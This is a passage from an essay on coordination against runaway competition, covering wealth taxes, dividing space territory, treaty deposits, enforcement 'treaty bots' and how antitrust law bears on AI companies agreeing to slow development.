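Within one country, a modest tax could offset much of the growth advantage that comes from reinvesting everything. Suppose a community that spends money on its members' lives grows 8 percent a year, while another reinvests everything and grows 10 percent. An annual tax of about 1.8 percent on the second community's wealth would bring its growth down to 8 percent. But some of its members may be saving for a good life later, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, while others may want growth for its own sake. Both groups behave identically while they are growing, so officials must either tax them alike, which penalizes the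 people saving for later, or judge their motives. Neither approach slows a neighboring country that has no such tax.

Property rights in space would address the waste in Hanson's model of colonization. If governments divided the galaxies by lot before anyone left, nobody would gain territory by burning more fuel to arrive earlier. The division would be hard to enforce at the destination, because a probe traveling at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after any warning of its approach. Inspectors could much more easily check probes before launch and allow only those whose AI would refuse to land in somebody else's star system. Intent alignment would help a great deal if the owners wanted to keep the agreement or inspectors could verify the probe's instructions. But whoever controlled the launch sites would decide who could leave, and the original division might bind people for billions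 of years.

Bans target agents with locust-like values, which no treaty can satisfy. A law would have to define these agents, and selection might then favor those just inside the legal limit. A business that cares nine-tenths about growth and one-tenth about its customers isn't quite a Locust, but it may still outgrow a kinder business. If lawmakers kept lowering the limit, the ban could eventually cover anyone with ambition. Some of the inspection a ban requires may happen anyway, since governments have other reasons to look for dangerous minds, such as preventing anyone from creating a sadistic AI or one that helps people build catastrophic weapons.

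Treaties leave the most room to change course later, but countries often can't trust them. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the territory 60–40 and avoid the war. But the first country would then be stronger and could demand the rest.

One solution is for each country to hand over a deposit that it loses if it cheats. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues to do this for climate treaties. If cheating would gain a country $5 billion and inspectors would catch it 40 percent of the time, the deposit has to be more than $5 billion divided by 0.4, or $12.5 billion, to deter it. The country would get its money back when the treaty ended.

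Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without taking further orders. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a trick in the software. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The code had to look correct to expert readers but accept fake ones. The winner did this by changing how many bytes of data the program analyzed.

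A treaty bot that worked perfectly would bring back the original dilemma. Rivals would trust it because nobody could change its instructions, but for the same reason nobody could correct a bad treaty. A treaty that lapsed after 20 years unless renewed would give the next generation a say, but it would also give every party a reason to start preparing in year 19 to compete again. Negotiators can't make a promise that is both completely binding and easy to revise, so they have to decide whether being stuck with a bad treaty or returning to competition would be worse. For an agreement to slow AI development, a short term with large deposits seems better than a permanent promise because people are still learning what the dangers are.

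### When slowing down looks like a cartel

AI companies that wanted to slow down together would face a small version of this problem. Their agreement might make AI safer, but it could also break antitrust law.

Antitrust law exists because rivals who agree to compete less usually harm their customers. If four companies agree to delay their next models, subscribers wait longer for a better product whether the companies are worried about safety, profits, or both. A group able to enforce a pause on its members could become the guild Carlsmith worried about, using the same arrangement to keep prices up or press for safety rules that a fifth company couldn't afford to follow.

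But fear of breaking the law could also keep companies, like the boards in Critch's story, in a race that all of them would like to slow. A company can do some safety work alone, such as testing its own models, but a pause may make sense only if its rivals pause too.

Lawmakers could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or regulators could publish guidance on what companies may discuss. Guidance would create less new power than an exemption, and regulators could change it as they learned more. But it would give companies less protection if they agreed to something as drastic as a joint pause.

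Legislators could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace themselves, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The power to slow the industry would belong to a government that voters can remove, and a later legislature could repeal the law. Companies in other countries could still go faster unless their governments passed similar laws.
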